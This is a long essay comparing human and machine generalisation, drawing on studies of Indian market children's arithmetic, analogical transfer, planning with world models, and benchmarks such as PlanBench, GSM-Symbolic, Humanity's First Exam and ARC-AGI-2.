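The same study tested arguments such as "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors." This is invalid, and people usually notice. If "are professors" is replaced with "also write essays", the argument is still invalid, but people are much more likely to accept it because the conclusion is believable. The models had the same bias. They may have learned it from text written by people, or people and models may both have adapted to a world in which most of what they hear or read is believable. Either way, reasoning better about familiar content does not make a system different from people.

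### Sums in the market and sums at school

Students seldom practise puzzles about tumours or cards, so failing at them may be weak evidence about skills that people use every day. The best evidence on such a skill comes from *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), which studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi and 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling.

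Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods from each child. They might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out both prices, add them to get 37 rupees, and give change from a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, at least 95% of the 201 children got each sale right by the second try, and most did it in their heads. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children school exercises and paper to work on. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, although most had stayed at school long enough to have been taught how. When the researchers read out a similar division instead, 3% solved it.

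In Delhi, the researchers also asked 400 children about imaginary sales that were less and less like their own work. With their own goods at the usual price, 96% of the children found the right total. This fell to 88% when the price was new, 69% when there was a second item, and 61% when both items were also sold in unfamiliar units (for example, by the piece instead of by weight). Meanwhile, the proportion using pen and paper rose from 4% to 41%. Banerjee and colleagues think that children faced with an unfamiliar problem fell back on school methods they had never mastered. At their stalls, many used shortcuts, such as working out 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus 43.

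The schoolchildren had the opposite difficulty. In Delhi, 56% of them could do the written division, compared with 15% of the working children. But when they ran a pretend shop in their classroom, with plastic goods and money, only 51% to 69% got each total right, even with paper and unlimited time. In a later version with a time limit and no paper, 10% gave the right change.

In one question, meant to be familiar to both groups, a boy called Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market, where a kilogram of peas costs 100 rupees and a kilogram of tomatoes costs 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. The children had to work out how much money he had left. Without paper, 36% of the working children gave the correct answer, 137 rupees, at the first attempt, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren. Offering the schoolchildren rewards made no significant difference to their results,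 and encouraging the working children did not improve their school arithmetic. Abhijit Banerjee told MIT News that the revelation for him was "that the one doesn't translate into the other".

A well-known 1985 study by Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann found something similar among five street vendors in Recife, Brazil, whose average age was 11. The vendors got nearly every sum right while selling, but only about 74% right when the same problems came in a school-style test. The Indian study is far larger and also tested whether school arithmetic carries over to the market.

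The gaps between market and school arithmetic don't show that a change of wording is enough to disable a skill. The Indian children were not assigned to markets or schools at random, and the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead. The exercises in the two settings also differed in the operations they required, the number of steps and the time available. When Banerjee and colleagues used the same numbers in spoken addition and multiplication problems with and without a concrete setting, the differences were much smaller. Working children got 72% right with the setting and 64% without it, while schoolchildren got 73% and 78%. Most of the large gaps must therefore come from something other than wording. But these other factors also differ between real markets and real schools, so a child moving from one to the other would still face the whole gap.

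### How far is far?

A student who misses the link between a fortress and a tumour and a child who cannot do school division have both failed to transfer what they know, but at very different tasks. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci argue that the long dispute over far transfer has made little progress because researchers keep comparing experiments like these without specifying how they differ. They propose nine dimensions, three of which describe what is transferred: the type of skill, the change in performance that the researcher measures, and how much the person has to remember. The other six describe how the context changes, and are easiest to understand when applied to the two cases.

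| Change of context | From the general to the doctor | From the stall to school sums |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | War to medicine | Arithmetic in both |
| Place | Same session | Same market |
| Time | A few minutes | Skill built up over a long period |
| Purpose | Memory test to problem-solving | Making a sale to taking a test |
| Other people | Small group in both | Customer to examiner |
| Form | Written in both | Mostly spoken to written |

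The student has to work in a very different subject while most other things change little, whereas the child still does arithmetic but for a new purpose and in a new form. Barnett and Ceci conclude that looking for a single measure of how much far transfer people achieve is misguided.

Brain training often targets executive functions, such as holding information in mind and resisting distraction. A meta-analysis of many experiments found large benefits for closely related tasks but no significant effect on distant ones. If people were as flexible as the contrast implies, one might expect some of the benefit to spread. However, studies of computer programming, music and education in general have found benefits for distant tasks, so the brain training results do not settle how well people generalise.

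These experiments are also limited as evidence about the contrast between people and machines, because they compare people with an ideal reasoner who uses everything they know. A person can fall well short of that ideal and still generalise far better than a machine.

### Breadth in place of transfer

The argument about machines starts from the fact that a system has to generalise far only when it meets something far from its training. If training covers enough of the world, this will rarely happen. Let u be the share of cases that are unfamiliar to a learner, a its error rate on familiar cases and b its error rate on unfamiliar ones. Its overall error rate is

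(1 − u) × a + u × b.

In an invented example, a person and a model do the same job, and both get 2% of familiar cases wrong. The person finds 20% of cases unfamiliar and gets 10% of those wrong, so their overall error rate is 3.6%. The model gets half of unfamiliar cases wrong, but only 2% of cases are unfamiliar to it, so its overall error rate is about 3.0%. An employer looking only at the results would think the model slightly better at the job, even though it generalises much worse.

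Broad training can also reduce b, as the cow detector and Lake and Baroni's network illustrate. Varied examples make narrow rules fail while the learner can still replace them. A broadly trained system may therefore do better even on cases its training did not include.

The obvious objection is that no collection of examples can cover every situation. If a situation has 20 features that matter, and each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible situations, over three million for each of the 30 trillion words that LeCun says the largest models are trained on. A system that copes with most of them must therefore be doing more than looking up cases. LeCun's own version of the objection is about what counts as intelligence. The Decoder, a news site, reports that he quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that defines intelligence as "what you do when you don't know". On that view,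 a model with a tiny u and a large b is knowledgeable but not intelligent.

In the invented example, the model loses its advantage if the share of cases unfamiliar to it rises from 2% to a little over 3.3%. A change in the law or a new kind of customer could easily cause such a rise, and nobody could foresee it from past results. The model's errors would also be concentrated in cases where nobody has an answer to copy, which may be the ones people most want help with.

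The reply is that human experience is limited too. The children in Delhi became less accurate as the imaginary sales moved further from their own stall, and no individual has read or heard more than a tiny fraction of what a large model is trained on. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who treats having limits as a special defect of machines. It doesn't show that people and machines do equally badly beyond those limits, which is what Sutskever's claim is about. The human experiments suggest that b is higher for people than one might have guessed, but we can't use them to compare it with b for a current model.

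How easily a learner recovers also matters. One vague sentence was enough to help most of Gick and Holyoak's students recover. But a hint to round the numbers or to imagine a concrete setting made no significant difference to the Indian working children's answers.

### Is human intelligence general at all?

In December 2025, LeCun went further and denied that people have general intelligence. According to The Decoder, he called the concept "complete BS" on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* and complained that people use it to mean human-level intelligence. He pointed out that other animals are better than people at many tasks. Briefly's *Is 'artificial general intelligence' an illusion?* quotes him as saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion". He argued that people judge their own generality by the problems they can conceive of, so they don't take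 into account the ones they can't.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to solve any problem. The Decoder quotes Hassabis as saying that brains "are in fact extremely general". He accepted that neither people nor machines are perfectly optimal. *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash* paraphrases him as saying that both are still general enough to learn an enormous range of tasks.

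Tenenbaum's number game shows how LeCun and Hassabis can both have a point. A program that accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 could be following any of 2¹⁰⁰ rules, or about 10³⁰. Tenenbaum needed only about 5,000 of them to predict people's answers well. Most of the rest are arbitrary lists that nobody could learn from a few examples, which is the kind of limit LeCun has in mind. But those lists hardly ever matter to anyone, and some of the rules people find natural turn out to be useful in subjects their ancestors never studied, so Hassabis can reasonably call human learning general.

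The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "general". No learner can do well in every world, so neither people nor any possible machine can be general in the sense of "able to learn anything". People are general in the sense of "able to learn most of what people care about", but only testing can show whether AI is too. Hassabis himself did not think it was in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

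### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between people and machines depends on which people are chosen. On the question about Vishal, human performance was 36% or 1%, depending on whether the children worked in a market. Education also matters, but Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the card puzzles with arbitrary rules. A model that scored 40% on such puzzles would be far above Wason's students and perhaps level with the mathematicians.

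Practice is harder to equalise. The schoolchildren in Delhi had more schooling than the working children but almost no practice at handling transactions, so neither group was simply more experienced. Similarly, a model may have trained on thousands of problems in the style of a test that people are seeing for the first time. Experimenters can give the people some practice or keep that style of problem out of the model's training, but they cannot match everything a person and a model have learned beforehand. It is more realistic to report how much relevant practice each side has had and measure how quickly scores improve with more.

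Tools and time can matter more than either. The schoolchildren got 96% of the imaginary sales right with paper and no time limit, but only 10% right when they had to make change quickly and without paper in the pretend market. The tasks were not identical, so paper and time account for only part of the gap, but either result alone would give a very misleading idea of what the children could do. For a language model, writing out intermediate steps plays a similar role to paper. Lampinen and colleagues found that it could improve a strong model's answers to card puzzles with arbitrary or nonsense rules, so a fair comparison would let both people and models write out their working, or neither.

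Finally, the contrast depends on whether one measures average or best performance. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, as Gick and Holyoak's students did without the hint, the chance that at least one of ten people working independently solves it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The same evidence could show that people usually fail or that a group of ten usually succeeds. This choice affects every test with a human baseline, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no stated goal. It also affects how to interpret Lake and Baroni's result, since they compared the best of ten networks with an average for people.

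## The case that planning and goal-setting are the missing parts

Sutskever blames poor generalisation on the way machines learn. Others think that AI systems have lacked a few particular abilities and will generalise much better once they have them. On this view, a system can cope with a situation unlike anything in its training if it can find out how things work there, choose a goal and work out how to reach it.

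*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) names four such abilities. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designs tests of how AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks.

| Component | What it involves | Example: an unlabelled machine in a rented kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Acting in order to get information | Pressing a button to see what happens |
| Modelling | Turning observations into a model that predicts what will happen | Working out that the left button heats the water |
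| Goal-setting | Identifying a desirable future state without instructions | Guessing from the spout and the cups that the machine makes coffee, and deciding to make some |
| Planning and execution | Finding a path of actions to that state, and correcting it on the way | Filling the tank, heating the water, and refilling the tank if it runs dry |

The foundation's two earlier tests, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, focused on modelling. ARC-AGI-3 tests all four components. The foundation argues that current models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field. The claim about people is too strong, because most of the children in Kolkata who could price potatoes in their heads failed at written division.

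*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about systems that can act. Adjusting a model's weights won't enable it to answer a question about yesterday's news unless the data used for the adjustment includes that news. A system that recognises the problem can look the answer up, and it can use a calculator for a twenty-digit multiplication. The paper's formal result is that outside resources extend what a system can handle, which Wang and colleagues admit is true by definition.

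Being able to act does help, though, when two possible worlds look identical in training but have opposite answers for new cases. An agent that can try something and watch the result may be able to find out which world it is in.

### How planning works

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting what each would lead to. The predictions come from a world model, an internal model of what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions.

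Imagine three rooms in a row, A, B and C. A robot is in A, a parcel is on the floor in B, and the parcel has to end up on the floor in C. The robot can move left, move right, pick up or put down. Planning then goes as follows:

1. The robot works out the current state, which is "robot in A, parcel in B".
2. Its world model predicts the effect of each action. Moving right would put the robot in B, while picking up would do nothing because A is empty.
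3. The goal provides a test for any predicted state: is the parcel on the floor in C?
4. A search looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a state that passes. There are 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four actions, and only one works: right, pick up, right, put down. No shorter sequence does.
5. The robot carries out the first action or two, observes the new state and plans again if necessary.

The search does not have to check all 256 sequences. The robot can be in three places and the parcel in four (the three rooms and the robot's gripper), so there are only 12 states. Once the search has found a quickest way to reach a state, it can ignore other ways to reach that state.

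The last step matters if something goes wrong. If the parcel slips out of the gripper as the robot leaves B, the robot arrives in C without it. Planning from there gives left, pick up, right, put down. Without looking again, the robot would try to put down the missing parcel in C and then stop.

Planning could help with generalisation because one world model can serve many goals. If the parcel has to go to A instead, a planner can use the same model to find the new sequence (right, pick up, left, put down) without further training. A robot that had only memorised the first sequence would take the parcel to the wrong room. The car wash question has a similar structure. Walking gets the person to the car wash but leaves the car at home, so it fails the goal test at any distance.

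Some good plans cannot be written as a fixed sequence of actions. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent facing two doors. Either door leads to the goal in 10 steps, but one of them, chosen at random, is locked, and trying it first adds 8 steps. Guessing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, so an agent that checks first always takes 12. A planner that considers only fixed sequences would count the visit to the switch as 2 wasted steps. To recognise the value of checking the switch, it has to consider plans in which later actions depend on what the agent observes.

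### World models and value functions

Engineers could write the parcel robot's world model by hand, but LeCun proposes that machines learn theirs, largely by watching. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines a design with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state, a world model predicts future states, and an actor proposes sequences of actions. A cost module rates how bad a predicted state would be with a single number. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a "configurator" adjusts the other modules to the task. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the process.

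LeCun's example is a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery, and so can predict a skid without having had one. A model that makes such predictions doesn't have to predict everything. A driver needs to predict what nearby cars will do, but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will be. LeCun also wants planning to work at several levels. A cook making crêpes can predict well in advance that the batter will need mixing and then frying, but can predict exact hand movements only a moment ahead. Each stage of the high-level plan becomes a subgoal for more detailed planning.

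LeCun still holds this view. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI, and considers large language models a dead end.

With LeCun's participation, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small system along these lines. One network turns each camera image into a short list of numbers, z. Another takes z and an action and predicts the next z. The experimenters specify the goal with a picture, which the first network also converts into numbers, z_goal. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

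‖z_predicted − z_goal‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. It begins with random sequences of actions, keeps the best, tries variations on them and repeats. The system has only 15 million weights and learned from recordings that contained no rewards or instructions. It can perform simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position. It does not choose its own goals, however, and LeCun's 2022 outline left open how to build the configurator.

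The cost module in LeCun's design includes a trainable "critic" that predicts future costs. It is much like a value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates how well things are likely to turn out from the current state. Sutskever explained to Patel that in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function lets it learn sooner. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and someone who abandons an approach to a proof after a thousand steps can learn to avoid it without finishing the proof.

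Sutskever suggested that emotions shape the human value function. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions are useful in a wide range of situations because they are simple, although he noted that hunger guides people badly when food is abundant.

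One case recalled from memory is weak evidence for this theory. Sutskever also doesn't think a value function is the missing part. He told Patel that anything you can do with one, you can do without it, only more slowly, and that poor generalisation is the more fundamental problem.

### Where goals come from

When nobody states the goal, an agent can try to infer it from cues, using the same calculation as in Tenenbaum's number game. Suppose an unfamiliar game is played on an 8 × 8 board, and the first level ends when the player lands on the only blue square, which is at the edge. The goal might be to reach the blue square or to reach any of the 28 edge squares. If any edge square would do and the player was equally likely to arrive at each, the level would have ended on the blue one with probability 1/28. The evidence therefore favours the blue square by 28 to 1. The player could check by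 visiting an edge square that isn't blue in the next level. As in the number game, the inference depends on which goals the player considers.

An agent can also invent a goal. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to make up a game for one player. The 98 games showed a lot of physical common sense. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

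Davidson and colleagues translated each game into a program that scores a record of what the player did. For example, a program might award a point whenever the player throws a ball and it comes to rest in the bin. Such programs can express goals that a picture of the final state cannot. One participant's game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A picture of the block on the desk would not show whether the player had followed those rules.

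Writing the games as programs also showed how people combine old ideas with new ones. When components that differed only in their objects were counted as the same, the five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the 126 different components appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues then built a system that generated new games. It learned to distinguish the human games from randomly damaged versions, and used this ability to select among programs that it had altered and recombined. When 100 people rated the results, their ratings did not differ significantly between human games and generated games of the same broad types. They rated generated games of types that no participant had proposed as less human-like and less fun than human games, so the system did worse when it moved away from its examples. It also only had to write goals that looked human, not decide which ones were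 worth pursuing.

Some training methods take goals from an agent's own experience. They treat a place the agent reached later in a recording of its movements as though it had been the goal, which provides plenty of practice without anyone setting tasks. However, these goals are no more varied than the experience they come from. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods in a simulated pair of rooms where the longest trips took about 90 steps. When the recordings were only 16 steps long, the methods failed, probably because distant goals were unlike any used in training.

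### When the predictions are wrong

The main objection to planning as a route to generalisation is that a plan is only as good as the predictions behind it. Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that all the predictions in a 20-step plan are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only an 82% chance of getting 20 steps in a row right, if errors are independent. Maes and colleagues found that errors accumulate in this way as their system predicts further ahead, so it carries out only the first few actions before planning again from a new observation.

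Replanning can help a great deal. Suppose each wrong prediction wastes one move, after which the agent sees where it is and continues. It still needs 20 successful moves, but they don't have to be consecutive. If it has time for 24 moves, it fails only if it makes five or more errors, so it succeeds about 99.4% of the time.

This assumes every mistake is reversible. If one error in ten is fatal, each move has a 95% chance of success, a 4.5% chance of being wasted and a 0.5% chance of ending the attempt. Even with unlimited time, the chance of completing all 20 steps is (0.95/0.955)²⁰, or about 90%. If every error is fatal, the chance is again 36%.

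Chowdhury and colleagues use the example of thin ice to illustrate the problem. The direct route to a goal takes 10 steps, but halfway along there is a 50% chance of falling through and being stuck until the episode ends at step 50. This route therefore takes an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, whereas walking around the ice takes 20. A world model like that of Maes and colleagues predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is somewhere between crossing safely and falling in, so the planner does not account for the danger and crosses the ice.

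To avoid this, Chowdhury and colleagues had their planner sample several possible futures and judge them by the expected time to the goal rather than their distance from it. They taught it to estimate that time from recordings in which agents fell into holes but never climbed out, so it learned that getting in is quick and getting out takes a very long time. This estimate is a kind of value function. Their planner had the highest average success rate of those they compared on nine simulated tasks.

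Errors in a new context are often correlated. Suppose a robot's world model predicts that pushing opens every door, and the robot meets one that has to be pulled. It pushes, sees that the door is still shut, plans again and pushes again. Seeing the shut door corrects the robot's estimate of the current state but leaves the wrong rule in its world model. Its plans won't improve until it learns that some doors have to be pulled.

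More search can even lead to worse plans. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a broad search can select the very plans whose value the model estimates unreliably. As an invented example, suppose one plan in a hundred is bad but gets the model's top score. A search that considers 10 random plans has about a 10% chance of including such a plan, while one that considers 500 has about a 99% chance.

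### Language models from PlanBench to 2026

A language model has no separate search module like the one in LeWorldModel, but it may not need one. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a network to propose and refine sequences of actions directly. On several simulated tasks, the network matched or beat planners that search, and it took less time per decision. Training can evidently teach a network to do much of what a search does.

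For some years, language models planned badly. *PlanBench* (2022) tested them on Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 failed most of its Blocksworld problems. By September 2024, the best ordinary language model could solve 62.6% of 600 problems with three to five blocks, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). When the researchers disguised the same problems by changing the words for objects and actions, no ordinary model reached 5%. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the words back raised its score only to 10%.

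OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. But it solved only 23.6% of longer problems, which needed at least 20 moves. When Valmeekam and colleagues made the goals impossible to reach, it correctly labelled only 27% of the problems as unsolvable.

Later models are far better at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in eight areas, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They also made a version in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names. A program checked whether each plan worked.

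| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planning program | 234 | 234 |

Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. To get a 200-step plan right half the time, a model must get each step right about 99.65% of the time, or catch its own mistakes while reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight areas despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped it there. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than it had with normal names. The specialised programs still need much less compute, and Corrêa and colleagues say they keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

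Familiarity may still make some difference. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro produced highly efficient plans both in Blocksworld and in an equivalent problem about rewriting a graph. It performed worse on the graph problem, probably because its training data did not include that form.

All these tests tell the model the rules and the goal. Models do worse when they have to work out more for themselves. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning about spatial relations such as order, enclosure and knots. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had outdone the specialised planners, averaged 4.2% on the planning tasks and 19.2% on the reasoning tasks. The low reasoning score suggests that much of its difficulty was probably in understanding the spatial relations rather than in searching for a plan. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged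 49.8% on planning. On the easy level it scored 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people.

### Planning in a new maze

Two experiments with much simpler agents tested whether planning helps in a new context. Sobal and colleagues trained a world model on random movements in a few mazes, then used it to plan in mazes with different layouts. Planning with the model generalised well after training on as few as five layouts. The methods that had learned to act without planning did not, although every method could reach 100% success when trained and tested on a single maze.

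The planner also adapted to a new goal without further training. When Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost, it fled from a pursuer instead of approaching a target. However, in the familiar pair of rooms it succeeded only 80% of the time, the lowest rate of the six methods compared. When the training recordings never showed an agent going through the door between the rooms, its success rate fell to 34%.

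Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) found less encouraging results in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned world model and value function, on up to 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and then tested it on new ones. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly, and too much planning made performance drop sharply. They then replaced the learned model with the game's own simulator, which makes no prediction errors. This helped more, but the agent still had a value function and habits of play learned from the old mazes, and it did much worse than one trained directly on the new mazes.

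Sobal and colleagues compared their planner with agents that could not plan and mostly failed in new mazes, whereas Hamrick and colleagues compared theirs with an agent that had practised in the test mazes. A planner can do much better than the agents that cannot plan and still do much worse than one that has practised. The Pac-Man agent also had to judge which positions would lead to a high score, while the other planner only had to compare predicted positions with a given target.

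Planning therefore provides one part of generalisation, which is combining known actions in new ways. It is most useful when the goal changes but the rules stay the same, as when the parcel has to go to a different room. It can also work in a new layout if the world model still predicts correctly there. But it requires a goal, a way to judge unfinished plans, and a world model that holds in the new context. Learning such a model from limited experience is itself a problem of generalisation, so adding a planner does not remove the difficulty that Sutskever described.

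## Whether models still succeed when familiar problems are changed

When Valmeekam and colleagues disguised their block-stacking problems, ordinary language models that had solved many of the originals could solve hardly any of the disguised versions. Models could evidently do well on a familiar kind of problem without having a general way to solve it. They may have met so many similar problems that they could recall what usually comes next. Nobody can tell from a score alone whether a model did this, because a recalled answer looks the same as one it worked out.

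Researchers change one aspect of a problem and keep the rest to try to tell whether a model is working out the answer or remembering it. The structure of a problem is the set of relations that determine its answer, and the surface is everything else, such as names, setting and wording. "A box holds 3 red pens and twice as many blue ones. How many pens is that?" has the same structure as "A cage holds 3 green parrots and twice as many grey ones. How many parrots is that?" Anyone who can work out the answer for pens can also work it out for parrots, but a model that only remembers the pen problem may fail.

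A test can also keep the surface of a familiar problem and change its structure. The car wash question looks like any other question about a short errand, but the car has to get there too. A model that relies on recall will tend to give the answer to the ordinary question. This mistake is stronger evidence of recall than a wrong answer about parrots, which could have many causes.

A model may score lower on altered problems even if it did not rely on recall to solve the originals. The new version may be harder, with larger numbers for example, or it may need a skill that the original did not. People also do worse in some unfamiliar settings, as the market children did with school division, so a careful study tests people on the altered problems too.

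### Kiwis and scrambled alphabets

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple changed the names and numbers in 100 problems from a widely used set of school arithmetic questions. Models generally got fewer of the new versions right, especially when the numbers changed. Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a remark that had no bearing on the answer. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

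Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, so using all of them is a shortcut that works until someone adds an irrelevant one. The answer 185 can't have come from a stored solution to the original problem. It more likely reflects a general habit of using every number given. Pupils may well have the same habit, and without figures for people it is hard to know how much models differ from them in this respect.

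In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) compared models with people on letter puzzles such as "if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" The answer is i j k m, because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. They then changed the alphabet, either by moving between 2 and 20 of its letters or by replacing the letters with symbols.

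One alphabet in *Response* (2023), an earlier test of the same kind on GPT-3, begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If x y l k changes to x y l w, then f z t n changes to f z t j, because j follows n in this alphabet. A solver who slipped back into the usual alphabet would answer f z t o.

According to the summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less accurate with altered alphabets, while people did about as well as with the usual alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came just before or after a given one, and the models usually answered correctly.

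The psychologists who first reported that GPT-3 could solve such analogies had already answered earlier versions of this criticism. One of them, Keith Holyoak, had run the experiments about the general and the doctor. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) presented evidence that language models can solve the altered versions too. They thought the difficulty lay in counting positions along an unfamiliar alphabet, and GPT-4 did well once it could write and run code to do the counting.

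The comprehension check does not rule this explanation out, because it required only one step along the alphabet, and small errors add up over several. The improvement with code also suggests that the model had not only memorised puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, because better counting would not then have helped. Still, the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study managed without a computer, so their finding that the models were less reliable stands.

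### Easy questions for the models of 2026

Those models are all several generations old, and their successors handle at least some surface changes much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved nearly as many of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems when the names in them were random as when they were meaningful.

SimpleBench, a test with more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, includes trick questions that resemble the problem of the small kiwis. Nine people averaged 83.7%. Its makers once stated that this was better than every model they had tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed it out. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, but people no longer have the large advantage they once had on such questions.

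The broadest recent evidence comes from Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 easy questions by Kelly and colleagues. They wrote new questions and kept only those that were simple to explain, that people could solve without special knowledge, and for which a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each of the 136 families consists of one such question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

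The five best models were nearly always right on a single try, but averaged only about 86% when they had to be right consistently. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Yet all five succeeded at least once on every family of problems.

Inconsistency of this kind can come from random errors or from recall of particular wordings. Suppose two models each give 75% correct answers on a family of four versions of a question. One makes random errors and gets each version right in about three out of four attempts. The other always gets the same three versions right and always fails the fourth, as a model relying on recall would. A score that counts only families answered entirely correctly penalises both models and cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart would require comparing how much a model's answers vary when the same version is repeated with how much they vary between versions.

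Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model that misreads the picture will fail even if it understands the question, so these failures are weak evidence about recall. The exam also contains only two families of questions on cause and effect, and none on analogies like those of Lewis and Mitchell.

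### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Another way to prevent recall is to write problems that have no familiar version. Chollet did this in 2019 with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and has two attempts to get every cell right. No two puzzles have the same rule, but all the rules use ideas that children normally acquire before the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles, which often combine several rules.

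The foundation describes these puzzles as easy for people, and two people scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden set. However, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that 1,729 crowd-workers averaged only 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. The often quoted human score of 100% therefore means that somebody could solve each puzzle, not that a typical person could solve them all.

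For several years, the leading systems searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes their progress as gradual. AI systems at first scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, according to IntuitionLabs, but scores then rose quickly.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the foundation's contest | 24.03% |
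| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added refinement software | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's contest winner | 91.25% |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because the contest entries had to run offline on limited hardware and the foundation scores different systems on different hidden sets.

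Most of the progress came from test-time adaptation. NVARC used test-time training, in which the system keeps training its network on each new puzzle before answering it. Three pairs of grids are very little to learn from, so such systems create extra pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours.

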